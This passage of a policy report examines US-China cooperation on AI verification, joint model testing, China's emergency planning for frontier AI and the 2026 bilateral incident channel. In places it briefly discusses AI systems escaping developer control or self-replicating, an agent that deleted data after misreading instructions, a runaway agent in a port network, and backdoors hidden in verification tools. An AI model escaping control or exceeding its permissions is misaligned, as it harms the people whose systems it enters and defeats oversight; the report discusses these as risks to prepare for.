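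Bucknall and colleagues are more hopeful, though about a narrower question. They ask which kinds of safety research rivals such as the United States and China could do together without harming themselves. Joint work could make AI more capable everywhere, help the rival catch up, expose secrets, or give the rival a chance to do damage. They consider these four dangers for research on verification, shared protocols, infrastructure and evaluation, and find verification and protocols the easier areas for cooperation.

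Their reasoning depends on the difference between confirming a claim and discovering new information. A tester who evaluates a model for biological skills has to use sensitive knowledge and may discover abilities that nobody knew about. Verifying that a model was trained on a stated dataset mostly shows whether the statement is true. The researchers compare this kind of verification with the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries flew over each other's territory with certified sensors of a fixed resolution, so each side knew in advance how much the other would see.

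They see risks in verification research. Inspectors in a data centre might learn about its security systems or the weaknesses of its hardware. A country that helps design a verification tool could hide a backdoor in it and later fake compliance. They suggest developing the tools in the open and paying people to find flaws.

The study shows that rivals could research verification together fairly safely, which doesn't refute Sacks's claim that verification doesn't work. Bucknall and colleagues themselves say that methods for checking the use of computing power are at an early stage. But Sacks's claim is too broad, because some promises are much easier to check than others.

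| Promise | How an outsider could check it | What could defeat the check |
|---|---|---|
| An open-weight model refuses to help with weapons | Download the model and test it | Users can retrain their own copies |
| A hosted chatbot refuses too | Send requests from ordinary accounts | The company could recognise the testers |
| The company tests models before release | Inspect its records | False or incomplete records |
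| Customers get the model that passed the tests | Hardware attestation | Tampering with chips, or a backdoor |
| Nobody is training a model above an agreed size | Monitor computing power and spot-check chip shipments | Chips at undeclared sites |

Sacks's argument is strongest about the last promise, and the slowdown he was discussing, in developing the most advanced AI, would depend on that promise. He is wrong about the first. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, so American officials can check many claims about them without asking anyone in China. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested several DeepSeek models and reported that they were less secure than American ones. Chinese testers can't examine closed American models as thoroughly.

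The history of nuclear verification also gives Sacks less support than he implies. Washington and Moscow signed a treaty limiting the size of underground nuclear tests in 1974, but it didn't enter into force until 1990, partly because Washington doubted it could measure Soviet explosions accurately enough. In 1988 the two countries worked on the measuring method together, before they could rely on it, and each measured a test at the other's site. Bucknall and colleagues cite this Joint Verification Experiment as cooperation that advanced arms control.

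Chinese scientists have backed similar work on AI. The IDAIS meeting in Venice in September 2024 called for international funds to support research on verification. The signatories hoped this research would first help governments check developers' safety claims and later let states check each other's. China's labelling rules have also given it some practical experience with marking AI-generated content, one of the verification techniques Bucknall and colleagues discuss. Hardware is the bigger gap, and the WIC gives it a single line in a table. The study on cooperation between rivals has 22 authors, none of whom lists a Chinese affiliation, so it still lacks Chinese views on which checks would be tolerable.

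### The network of AI safety institutes

Some governments already test models together, though China isn't among them. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began with a pilot test of Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from the American company Meta. The pilot covered general academic knowledge, answers that departed from a supplied text, and performance in several languages. According to Bucknall and colleagues, the testers used two software tools, Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot. Later exercises tested AI agents in areas including fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cybersecurity.

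For the pilot, even friendly governments chose topics that exposed no secrets and an open-weight model that everyone could run. This agrees with the finding that joint evaluation is among the harder areas for rivals to cooperate on. The WIC, by contrast, puts joint tests of dangerous capabilities near the start of its plan, and complains that only a few countries take part in the existing ones. It would probably have more success if it started with less sensitive topics, as the institutes did.

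China is outside the network but has contact with people in it. The Shanghai AI Laboratory already uses Inspect. Singapore, a member of the network, hosts the Singapore Consensus. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Singapore AISI, 2026) lists Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and Brian Tse of Concordia on its steering committee, alongside Bengio and Stuart Russell. CnAISDA could send testers from its member laboratories to a joint exercise.

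In a modest first exercise with China, British, Singaporean and Chinese testers could each run the same honesty and refusal benchmarks on one Chinese and one American open-weight model, with the same settings, and publish their scores side by side. They wouldn't need access to anyone's secrets or a formal seat for China in the network. If the scores differed, the testers could check whether the software, the wording of the questions or the marking was the cause. They would have to solve those problems anyway before any government acted on a warning from another country's laboratory.

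## Emergency plans for AI inside China

A warning about an AI model helps only if somebody has the authority to act on it and has decided beforehand what to do. Chinese officials designed the state's large emergency system for floods, earthquakes and epidemics, and have begun to extend it to AI. James Zhang, Miles Kodama, Zongze Wu, Michael Chen, Yue Zhu and Geng Hong (2026) propose a way to extend it further in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. Four of the six work at Chinese universities (Tsinghua, Tongji and Fudan), Chen is at Oxford, and Kodama is at Williams College in the United States. Two British organisations supported Zhang and Kodama.

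They want Chinese regulators to require every frontier AI developer to keep a frontier safety policy, in which the company promises in advance to apply particular safeguards if tests show that a model has a particular dangerous ability. Holden Karnofsky, who worked out the general form of these promises, argued that people who disagree about how soon such a model will appear can still agree on what to do if it does.

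Zhang and colleagues compare their aim to building codes that prevent fires, rather than to fire escapes. They mainly consider emergencies in which someone uses AI to build weapons of mass destruction or an AI system escapes its developer's control. They define a catastrophe as an event that causes at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage.

### How China handles other emergencies

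Chinese officials call their emergency management system "One Plan, Three Systems". The "plan" is a large set of plans that governments, ministries and companies draw up for particular kinds of emergency. The three systems are the institutions that take command, the procedures they follow and the laws behind them. China built this structure after the SARS epidemic of 2003. The Emergency Response Law, on which Zhang and colleagues build, divides the work into four phases: prevention and preparation, monitoring for warning signs, response and rescue, and recovery and rebuilding.

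The National Emergency Response Plan is China's top-level emergency plan. The party leadership and the State Council issued a new version in February 2025, the first in almost twenty years, according to a Peking University newsletter on urban governance. It divides emergencies into natural disasters, accidents, public health events and social security events such as terrorism. Governments issue warnings in four colours, from blue up to red. County governments normally command the response to an ordinary emergency, cities to a larger one and provinces to the two most serious grades. A higher level of government steps in if the one below can't cope. The Cyberspace Administration coordinates the response to incidents that involve network, data or information security.

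Zhang and colleagues write that the plan places AI security incidents next to earthquakes and infectious diseases, and infer that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophic AI risks. The Chinese text in Zhengzhou Daily (2025) supports this only in part. AI security is on the list of things officials should monitor but not on the list of emergency types, although that list does include network and data security incidents, as a kind of accident. The monitoring list also includes plant pests and unusual financial movements, so being on it doesn't mean that officials expect a catastrophe. The plan would clearly cover an AI-driven attack on a power company, but it is less clear whether it would cover a model that copied itself onto outside computers and did no damage.

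The party's later plan for 2026–2030 includes AI monitoring, early warning and emergency response, in wording close to Xi's in April 2025, according to AI Safety in China's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan*. But the State Council's separate plan for modernising the emergency system over the same years deals with workplace safety and disaster relief, according to Xinhua's *China issues plan to advance emergency response system modernization during 2026-2030* (2026). Planning for AI emergencies seems to be developing mainly from cybersecurity regulation.

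### The guide for generative AI incidents

The most practical official text is a guide to emergency response for generative AI services. TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, adopted it on 15 September 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee adopted guide on generated AI service security*. The guide is non-binding and helps companies carry out the government's 2023 rules on generative AI. MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025) reports that TC260 sorts incidents into ten categories, including harmful content, data leaks and cyberattacks.

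Companies grade incidents on four levels, based on the importance of the affected service or data, the business loss and the harm to society. AI Safety in China gives large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security as an example of the top level, and a mass leak of sensitive personal data as an example of the second-highest.

TC260 wants companies to set up and drill response teams, and to monitor the model's inputs, outputs and parameters in real time with automatic alerts. When something goes wrong, the team should grade the incident, contain it (for example, by suspending the service or retraining the model) and notify regulators. Afterwards, it should review what happened and update the plan.

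The guide's procedures are sensible for incidents that companies already know. However, AI Safety in China found only brief references to AI-driven cyberattacks, and none to other dangerous misuse or to loss of control. The guide classifies a chatbot explaining hacking techniques as a content incident, alongside illegal speech. A company could therefore follow the guide and still have no plan for a model that can help someone make a pathogen.

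### The proposal, step by step

Zhang and colleagues start from rules that already exist. A company that offers the public a generative AI service able to influence public opinion must register it and pass a security assessment before launch. Under the 2025 national standard, the company needs documents on its training data and on how it will monitor the service, and must test the model for 31 risks. They would extend this in five steps:

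1. The company writes a frontier safety policy and keeps it with its other registration documents. The policy names several danger thresholds above the current model's abilities and the safeguards for each.
2. The company adds tests for dangerous abilities to the security assessment. These can be question sets, tasks with many steps, or uplift studies, which measure how much more people can do with the model than with other tools.
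3. The company repeats the tests at set intervals.
4. If a result crosses a threshold, the company applies the safeguard it has prepared. This might be stricter filtering for a moderate danger, and no release for an extreme one.
5. The regulator approves registration only if the company has a policy and the model has passed the tests.

The first phase of emergency management covers writing the policy and preparing the safeguards, and the second covers repeated testing. For the response phase, Zhang and colleagues suggest that companies restrict access to the model and that cloud providers cut off the hardware an escaped system needs. For recovery, they recommend reviewing and simulating past incidents. They accept that their policies would do little against dangers nobody has thought to test for.

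They do not decide who should set the thresholds. A company might choose a threshold it never expects to reach. A regulator could set the same threshold for everyone but might be slow to change it when models or tests improve. As a starting point, they suggest that the regulator require every developer to run the Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests and report the results.

A bigger problem with using registration is that it might miss companies that only publish a model's weights or use a powerful model internally. In a *Science* article summarised by AI Safety in China, leading Chinese legal experts explain that the country's rules apply to providers of AI services and exempt research and the open-sourcing of models. The same experts want "a more cautious approach" to frontier models. Zhang and colleagues also suggest putting the duty into a future AI law, which could cover these companies if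 its drafters wrote it broadly enough.

### One model through the four phases

Suppose a fictional company in Hangzhou runs a chatbot called Heron that can also write and run code. The company has adopted the kind of policy that Zhang and colleagues recommend. Heron reaches the company's cyber threshold if it breaks into a simulated company network without human help in half of its attempts.

| Phase | Who does what | Who must be told |
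|---|---|---|
| Prevention and preparedness | The company sets the threshold and prepares three safeguards: filters for attack requests, identity checks on users of the coding tool, and a hold on publishing weights. It drills its response team. | The Cyberspace Administration, which sees the policy at registration |
| Monitoring and early warning | After an update, Heron breaks in seven times out of ten. The company applies the safeguards. | Under the proposal, the regulator. Under current rules, probably nobody, because no incident has happened. |
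| Response and rescue | A criminal uses a stolen customer account to break into a hospital group and copy patient records. The company closes the account and suspends the coding tool. The city or province takes command, depending on the grade. | The company and the hospital group each tell the authorities. |
| Recovery and reconstruction | The company finds out how the criminal passed its identity checks and revises its policy. Officials investigate the damage and who was responsible. | The governments concerned. For the gravest emergencies, investigators report to the central leadership. |

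The company's duty in the third phase comes from the 2023 rules, which require a provider that discovers misuse to stop it promptly, correct the problem and inform the authorities (Future of Life Institute, *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications*, 2025). The hospital group has a separate duty as a network operator under measures in force since 1 November 2025 (DLA Piper, 2025).

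The proposal would make the most difference in the second phase, because officials would learn of Heron's new ability earlier and could ask whether the identity checks were good enough. Otherwise, the regulator might first hear of the ability from the hospitals.

It could be unclear who is in command in the third phase. The Cyberspace Administration coordinates network incidents, the police ministry handles crime, and the health commission would be involved if patients couldn't get treatment. The national plan acknowledges that emergencies overlap but leaves officials to sort out each case. Zhang and colleagues refer to "relevant authorities" without specifying which.

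For the recovery phase, Zhang and colleagues recommend "blameless" reviews, in which engineers can describe their mistakes without fear of punishment. They don't discuss how this conflicts with the national plan, under which the findings of an official investigation are a basis for assigning responsibility. Engineers will probably be less frank in a company review if they expect investigators to read it. The company could keep its technical review separate from the state's inquiry, but only if officials agreed not to ask for it.

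### Two real cases

There seems to be no public record of a drill for this kind of emergency or of a formal activation of TC260's guide. The closest examples are two episodes from 2026.

OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, spread quickly through Chinese technology companies and local governments early in the year. In February the industry ministry's vulnerability database warned that outsiders could take control of it. In March the national computer emergency team warned that it could misunderstand an instruction and delete emails or production data. Regulators restricted its use in state-owned enterprises and government agencies, and an industry alliance told organisations to monitor it and shut it down if it behaved abnormally. Zhang and colleagues cite this response as a small-scale parallel to the measures they discuss. The authorities acted within weeks, but they were responding to ordinary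 faults in software already in use, and nobody had set a threshold for action in advance. The restrictions were also easiest to impose on state-run organisations.

In the other case, Z.AI delayed publishing the weights of its new model, GLM-5.3, in August 2026 because of the cybersecurity risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the model was nearly as good at hacking as American systems and that the vulnerabilities involved included some in the Linux kernel. Z.AI also offered to scan open-source projects for bugs. A delay gives defenders time to make repairs, which is the purpose of a safeguard in the second phase. But Z.AI made the decision itself and acknowledged that it would have no control over how people modified the model after release.

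Axios also reports that safeguards hindered Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, when it investigated a breach involving OpenAI's models. Guardrails kept the American models it turned to from helping, so it used Z.AI's previous model instead. People responding to a cyberattack need some of the same skills as the attacker, so a company that restricts hacking abilities should arrange access for emergency teams beforehand.

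### Yellow lines, red lines and company promises

Chinese companies could base their policies on the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published in July 2025. The yellow and red lines that the laboratory used in its tests come from this framework. A yellow line is an early warning, and a red line is the point at which to stop.

A company following the framework would estimate a model's abilities before training, using the known relation between performance and the amount of computing and data. It would test the model before release and keep monitoring it afterwards. One biological red line is lowering the barriers to acquiring and spreading harmful agents, and the recommended tests include the question sets WMDP-Bio and LAB-Bench. These question sets don't show whether a novice could obtain an agent. Uplift studies would measure that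 more directly, but they cost more and can themselves be dangerous.

The colours could also cause confusion. In the national emergency plan, yellow is the second-lowest of four public warning levels, while a yellow line in the framework is a company's internal threshold. If a laboratory announced a "yellow" result, officials might take it too seriously or not seriously enough.

No company has to use the framework, and companies' public promises are less specific. In December 2024, 17 companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed safety commitments under the state-backed AI Industry Alliance. They promised to assess models before release, test them throughout their life and fix problems promptly. In July 2025, companies updated the text at a session convened by CnAISDA, adding a pledge to assess the risk of abuse "in frontier fields". Five more companies signed.

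Three Chinese companies, MiniMax, 01.AI and Zhipu (now Z.AI), had already promised more at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Like the other signatories, they agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk, publish their safety policies, and not develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep the risk below the threshold. The three failed to publish their policies, as did some companies outside China. Zhang and colleagues point out that eight of the 20 signatories worldwide had not published theirs by December 2025.

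Chinese companies may do more than they disclose. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking ability without publishing the results. Concordia found that only three of 13 Chinese developers had published risk evaluations. In October 2026 its newsletter, AI Safety in China, reported that ByteDance had a new safety department. But how useful a policy is in an emergency depends on whether outsiders know what the company promised to do, and they can't learn that from private tests.

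### What Western companies and laws require

Twelve companies had published frontier safety policies by December 2025. Anthropic published the first, in September 2023. Its thresholds cover AI that can help with weapons of mass destruction or do AI research by itself. OpenAI's April 2025 policy covers biological and chemical capabilities, cyber capabilities, and AI self-improvement. In its February 2025 policy, Google DeepMind promised to share information with "appropriate government authorities" when a model reaches a critical level.

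Anthropic has shown how a threshold can trigger precautions without proof that a model has crossed it. In May 2025 it couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached its weapons threshold, so it released the model with stronger protection against theft and attempts to bypass its safeguards. This example is useful for China because the Shanghai laboratory also couldn't rule out that most models had crossed its yellow line for biological and chemical risks.

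However, the promises have become weaker. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. It cited a collective action problem, in which a company that stops alone may lose ground to its rivals without making the world safer. The policy director of METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, worried that without clear thresholds the danger could grow gradually and nobody would stop it. OpenAI's 2025 policy already allowed it to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

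Incident reporting was also patchy. The Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns on AI risk, found no published framework at Anthropic for reporting serious incidents when it updated its survey in November 2025. Anthropic had promised only to notify the US government of models that need stronger protection than its second safety level.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that such policies belong in law. A Chinese law would stop Chinese companies from gaining an advantage over each other by being careless, but it would not bind American companies. Chinese officials who feared falling behind might relax it for the same reason Anthropic gave.

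Several Western laws now require these policies:

- **The EU.** Under the code of practice, a developer defines tiers of risk by measurable abilities, including at least one tier that current models haven't reached, and estimates when it will reach that tier.
- **California.** Since January 2026, large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. Penalties go up to one million dollars.
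- **New York.** A nearly identical law takes effect in January 2027, with penalties of up to three million dollars for repeat violations.

The American penalties are small for companies that spend billions on AI. But the laws have one advantage over the Chinese proposal, which is that developers must publish their frameworks. Zhang and colleagues would have companies keep their policies with their registration documents but wouldn't require publication, so a foreign government or a Chinese hospital might never see them. Their proposal is stricter in another way, because neither American state approves models before release, while China already does so for public AI services. A Chinese regulator could therefore refuse a dangerous model, which would be much more effective than a fine afterwards.

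### Does a system for earthquakes suit software?

Some parts of China's emergency response system suit AI well. Under the national plan, officials must immediately report any event that could become a major emergency, whatever its current grade, and should raise the response level without hesitation for unlikely but extreme events. Both rules would help when an AI incident looks minor at first. The state has also adapted the system to incidents that nobody can see, such as data security incidents. The industry ministry's trial plan for these is based on the Emergency Response Law and uses the usual four grades.

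Detection is harder because the developer of a new AI model holds the best evidence about it and may have a financial reason to hide alarming results. Zhang and colleagues compare testing for dangerous abilities with the China Earthquake Administration's monitoring of seismic activity, but that agency has its own instruments.

An epidemic is a closer comparison, because the authorities depend on hospitals and local officials to report honestly. In January 2020 the police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for warning colleagues about a new disease. The 2025 plan forbids officials to delay, falsify, conceal or suppress urgent reports. A similar ban for AI would need to protect employees who report their own company, and it would still be difficult to enforce. Officials cannot hide an epidemic once enough people fall ill, but the theft of a model's weights may cause no visible harm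 for months.

A second difficulty is that local governments lead most emergency responses, because floods and fires happen in a particular place. In the Heron case, the company is in Hangzhou, the servers could be in Guizhou and the hospitals in six other provinces. The national plan allows for joint command or for the next level of government to take over, which here would be Beijing. An AI plan should therefore name a national agency to lead the first hour, before anybody knows where the victims are.

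In a flood, officials should warn everyone at once, but if an AI model finds a flaw in hospital software, a public warning also alerts criminals who haven't discovered it yet. The hospitals and the software maker need to hear first, as they in effect did when Z.AI delayed releasing its weights.

Officials can suspend a hosted service quickly, but they can't recall a model that people have downloaded. TC260's 2025 framework recognised that open-source models make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones, and proposed stronger assessment of how security flaws spread from these models. Sheehan and Singer (Carnegie Endowment, 2025) call this remedy unsatisfying. Once a model's weights are public, the useful emergency work is to protect the likely victims, for example by repairing software, backing up hospital records and screening orders for genetic material. TC260 wrote its guide mainly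 for companies that provide AI services, so the hospitals in the Heron case would need their own plan.

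## Warning other countries and responding together

All the hospitals in the Heron case were in China. If one had been in Malaysia, none of the Chinese rules in the Heron case would have required anyone to tell the Malaysian government. The WIC wants countries to agree on a procedure for such warnings and, in the worst emergencies, to act together. China and the United States took a small step toward this in September 2026, when they agreed to set up an incident channel.

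### The WIC's sequence

The WIC's November 2026 report builds the procedure up in stages:

1. Countries agree on common reporting fields, so that every incident report contains the same items.
2. They share near misses as well as incidents.
3. Each country names specialist contact points.
4. They agree on escalation criteria, meaning the conditions for passing a matter to more senior people or to other governments.
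5. They set deadlines.
6. They practise in joint exercises.

Suppose an AI agent run by a Korean company gets into the cargo system at the port of Rotterdam, and staff cut it off within minutes. With common fields, the Korean report could list the model, the time, the systems the agent reached and whether it is still running, in a form that Dutch engineers could compare with their own logs. With contact points, the Korean official would know which Dutch office to call and would reach somebody who understands AI agents. Both officials could use the escalation criteria to decide whether to alert a minister immediately.

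Common fields take little effort to adopt, and they would also make incident counts easier to compare. Getting companies to report near misses is harder, because a company that reports one admits a weakness to its regulator and perhaps to its competitors. American aviation deals with this by sending the reports to NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines and can't punish anyone. Since 1976 NASA has collected pilots' reports of near misses and removed the names before sharing them. An AI version would need a similar go-between that rival governments also trusted.

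Exercises come last in the sequence, but countries could hold the first one early. An afternoon's drill would show whether the phone numbers work and whether the night shift has an interpreter, and would help officials set realistic deadlines.

The WIC's 2025 report went beyond warnings and proposed joint emergency action, up to suspending dangerous research. Biologists did something similar in 1974, when a group of leading American scientists asked colleagues everywhere to hold off on certain gene-splicing experiments. Researchers largely complied until scientists agreed on safety rules at a conference in Asilomar, California, in February 1975. But few laboratories could do those experiments then, and none had a product to sell. A halt to AI research would cost companies a lot of money and give an advantage to anyone who cheated, and outsiders can't yet reliably detect a large training run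 at an undeclared site.

Washington also dislikes the idea. The Korean journalist 최 writes in *미중, 선전 APEC계기 AI 협력 틀 구축 논의, 기술패권 경쟁 속 실무협의* ("US and China discuss AI cooperation framework around Shenzhen APEC") that the Trump administration opposes calls to slow the development of advanced models, citing competition with China, and prefers to let companies manage safety themselves. More limited joint action looks possible. For example, cloud companies in several countries could close the accounts an escaped agent was using, or governments could distribute a software patch together.

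### The Venice statement

IDAIS scientists had already proposed an institution for AI emergencies in their Venice statement of September 2024. Yao, Bengio and the other signatories called AI safety a global public good and asked states to prepare for catastrophic risks that could arise at any time. Each country would have an AI safety authority, and an international body would bring these authorities together. The body would ensure that every state adopted a minimum set of measures, including model registration, disclosure and "tripwires", which are events or test results that trigger an agreed response. Experts and the authorities would also set up incident reporting and contingency plans.

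The Venice signatories want penalties for ignoring the global standards, and suggest that countries could make access to their markets depend on compliance. A developer in a country that ignored the standards might then lose foreign customers. This would put some pressure on hosted services, which need paying customers, but almost none on developers whose models people download for free. The statement leaves the thresholds for the tripwires to states and experts, who would have to agree on how to test for them.

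### What epidemics and reactors can teach

The International Health Regulations, which the WIC takes as its model for epidemics, bind 196 countries. Each government keeps a contact office that the World Health Organization (WHO) can reach at any hour. When officials receive a report of an urgent event, they have 48 hours to assess it, and they ask four questions:

- Is the effect on public health serious?
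- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

If the answer to any two of the questions is yes, the government must notify the WHO within 24 hours of the assessment. This method would suit AI better than a severity scale such as INES, because it doesn't require a common unit of harm. A runaway agent in a foreign network is unusual and has already crossed a border, so its home country would have to report it even if it had done no damage.

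The regulations worked badly at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. The WHO learned of the outbreak on 31 December 2019 from a public notice by Wuhan's health commission and from a disease-tracking mailing list. It asked China for details on 1 January, and China replied on 3 January, although the regulations require a first reply within 24 hours. The WHO's director-general declared an international emergency on 30 January, a week after his advisers had split over whether he should. In 2021 an independent panel led by Helen Clark and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf concluded that he could have declared it by 22 January. The panel also called February 2020 a lost month, because many governments waited to see what would happen even after the declaration.

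A deadline for notifying the WHO did little good while local officials were discouraging doctors from speaking. But the WHO could use public sources, so it didn't have to wait for formal notification. An AI incident centre would need the same freedom to follow up on reports from journalists, security companies and victims.

Governments also have a reason not to report problems. South Africa promptly reported the Omicron variant in November 2021, and within days other countries had banned flights from southern Africa. If a country is the first to report a dangerous fault in its own AI models, foreign regulators could likewise ban them.

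Qi Haotian, in the Brookings exchange with Chan and colleagues, also draws on public health, but he focuses less on the treaty than on the professional networks linking national authorities, laboratories, international organisations and private companies. He says the model is "not directly transferable". There is some support for his emphasis on networks in what happened during the pandemic. On 11 January 2020 a Chinese scientist's team released the virus's genome through an Australian colleague, a day before the Chinese government shared it with the WHO.

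Yang (2026) also argues for the health model in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*. Two governments with a secure line could defuse a missile crisis, but he thinks most AI risk isn't controlled by a chain of command.

The WIC's other model is nuclear accidents, where the rules followed a failure to warn. The reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986. Two days later, workers at a Swedish power station detected the radiation, and the Soviet government acknowledged the accident only that evening. Five months after the explosion, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. It requires a country to report at once any accident whose release of radioactive material has crossed or may cross a border in an amount that matters for safety abroad. The country can tell the affected states directly or through the International Atomic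 Energy Agency.

The convention lists what a report should contain, including the time and place, the likely cause, the nature of the release, the weather and the protective measures under way. This list is a good precedent for common reporting fields. The convention sets no deadline in hours, and reporting an accident with a nuclear weapon is voluntary. Governments would probably demand a similar exception for military AI. Under a companion convention, a country can ask others for help with an accident and decide which help to accept.

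Sweden's radiation monitors would have revealed the Chernobyl accident even if Moscow had stayed silent. A government may have no equivalent way to detect an AI incident, because an AI agent can enter a network without the owner noticing.

### American and Chinese talks, 2024 to 2026

American and Chinese officials held their first government dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Zheng Lefeng attributes its failure to the two countries' different policies and views of the threat, and to the political transition in the United States. In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed in Lima on human control of nuclear weapons. They also agreed to develop military AI prudently and responsibly, according to the White House statement, which Pravda's *O jadrových zbraniach by nemala rozhodovať umelá inteligencia* ("AI should not decide on nuclear weapons") quotes in Slovak. Trump and Xi met in Busan in October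 2025, and Zheng says the meeting produced an explicit call for more cooperation on AI.

Accounts of the Beijing summit in May 2026 differ. CISS wrote that the two presidents had agreed to launch government talks. According to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, they discussed an official dialogue but didn't formalise it. Choi, citing a South China Morning Post report, says the governments had planned to start formal negotiations after the summit but disagreed about the scope and timing. They instead added AI to trade talks in New York between the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng.

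After that meeting, on 20 September, Bessent said the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Five days later in Washington, Trump and Xi endorsed an AI communication channel, according to the White House announcement reported in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The two governments also set up regular talks. The White House called them the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said the two sides would meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The Chinese foreign ministry called them the "China-US AI Dialogue".

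A commentary on Huxiu, a Chinese technology site, argues from the dates that the channel resulted from an incident CNN reported on 18 September, in which the US military nearly boarded a Chinese cargo ship in the spring. According to CNN, an AI chatbot had helped to produce an intelligence report claiming that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft were already in the air when a senior analyst found the report baseless. The Pentagon declined to comment. The commentary acknowledges that neither government has connected the incident to the channel, and Choi's account, in which the talks had been planned since May, makes the link less likely.

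In October technical officials worked on a basic framework for incidents and hoped to finish it before the presidents met in Shenzhen. They were also considering a standing body that would include researchers and companies. On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations, an American non-profit, that the two countries were building a direct channel to promptly report serious incidents involving their own models. They would also share good practices for testing models before release, according to Report, an Azerbaijani news agency. A week later it was still unclear who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)).

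The clearest result of Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November concerned weapons. Bessent said the next day that the two leaders had agreed no major military operation should begin without a human involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This would go well beyond the Lima agreement, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons. But Bessent said it in a television interview, before Washington had published its own account. In its account, China pledged more cooperation on AI in general, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. NDTV also quotes Zhu Feng of Nanjing University, who warned against "excessive illusions" about what summits could change.

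The next AI dialogue was due on 27 November. Officials prepared it within the two countries' trade consultations, according to Taiwan's United Daily News. Relations were getting worse at the time. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened limits on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms*, an Associated Press story carried by WPXI, reports that three US agencies warned American companies on 30 November about growing risks in China, and that Beijing called the warning a smear. Trump and Xi still expected to meet again in Miami in December.

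### What Chinese experts want from the channel

Sun Chenghao of CISS wants the channel to have named contacts, emergency procedures and a way to classify incidents. These would help the two governments establish facts and intentions early in a crisis, when the main danger is misinterpretation. He thinks they could do this without first trusting each other, as long as they accept that they share some weaknesses. In China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026), he adds that the arrangement should identify the responsible departments, specify which incidents require notification, and bring officials and technical experts together regularly. Several departments may have to coordinate because AI affects so many fields. His colleague Zhou Bo wants clear conditions under which one side should contact the other.

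The most detailed list comes from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, in Wallstreetcn's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("Yuyuan Tantian: what the November China–US AI dialogue will discuss"). It says the two governments should first agree on what counts as a major risk and which model behaviour counts as a serious loss of control. They would then decide which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what happens if one side fails to report. Both could use the record of reported cases to learn how the risks develop.

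Yuyuan Tantian reflects official opinion more than scholarly opinion and cites people involved in the Chinese negotiations, so its demand for consequences is notable. The health regulations have no penalty for late notification, and a government that ignored the channel would be hard to punish without ending the dialogue. The account also calls for more countries to be heard, and quotes a California state senator, Jerry McNerney, who thinks his state could build trust with China while the US federal government moves slowly. A state can share its experience of regulation, but it can't run a national security hotline.

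Gilad Abiri, writing in the Chinese business magazine Caixin on 24 November, wants the discussion to move on to what developers must do before they release a system. Good testing might prevent some of the incidents the channel is meant to handle.

American experts expect similar cooperation but would start smaller. In China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), Kyle Chan recommends "selective sharing", starting with limited information about worrying incidents, some of it already public, rather than negotiating detailed disclosure duties. Matt Sheehan hopes for a way to communicate about fast-moving incidents that cross borders. James Lewis, who has negotiated with China, rejects arms control as a framework for now because the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data such negotiations need.

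### Threshold, staff, secrecy and distrust

China and the United States have not agreed on a threshold. The September announcement refers simply to "AI incidents". The American proposal covered threats to national security, and Bessent's November version covered serious incidents involving a country's own models. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asks whether an incident means a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash. According to Huxiu, the two sides disagree about who decides that a threat is serious, and China objects to letting either side define the threshold alone.

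Bessent's phrase "its models" also leaves a gap. If someone in Brazil downloads a Chinese open-weight model and uses it to attack an American company, China might not know about the attack, and might not consider it an incident involving its model.

VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, gathered several suggestions. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks a likely trigger is an autonomous agent that gains unauthorised access to computers in either country. Chan would look for serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI attack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's trigger would apply while an agent was still exploring a hospital's network, whereas Chan's might apply only after the wards had lost their records. But reporting every unauthorised login would soon produce more alerts than anyone could read.

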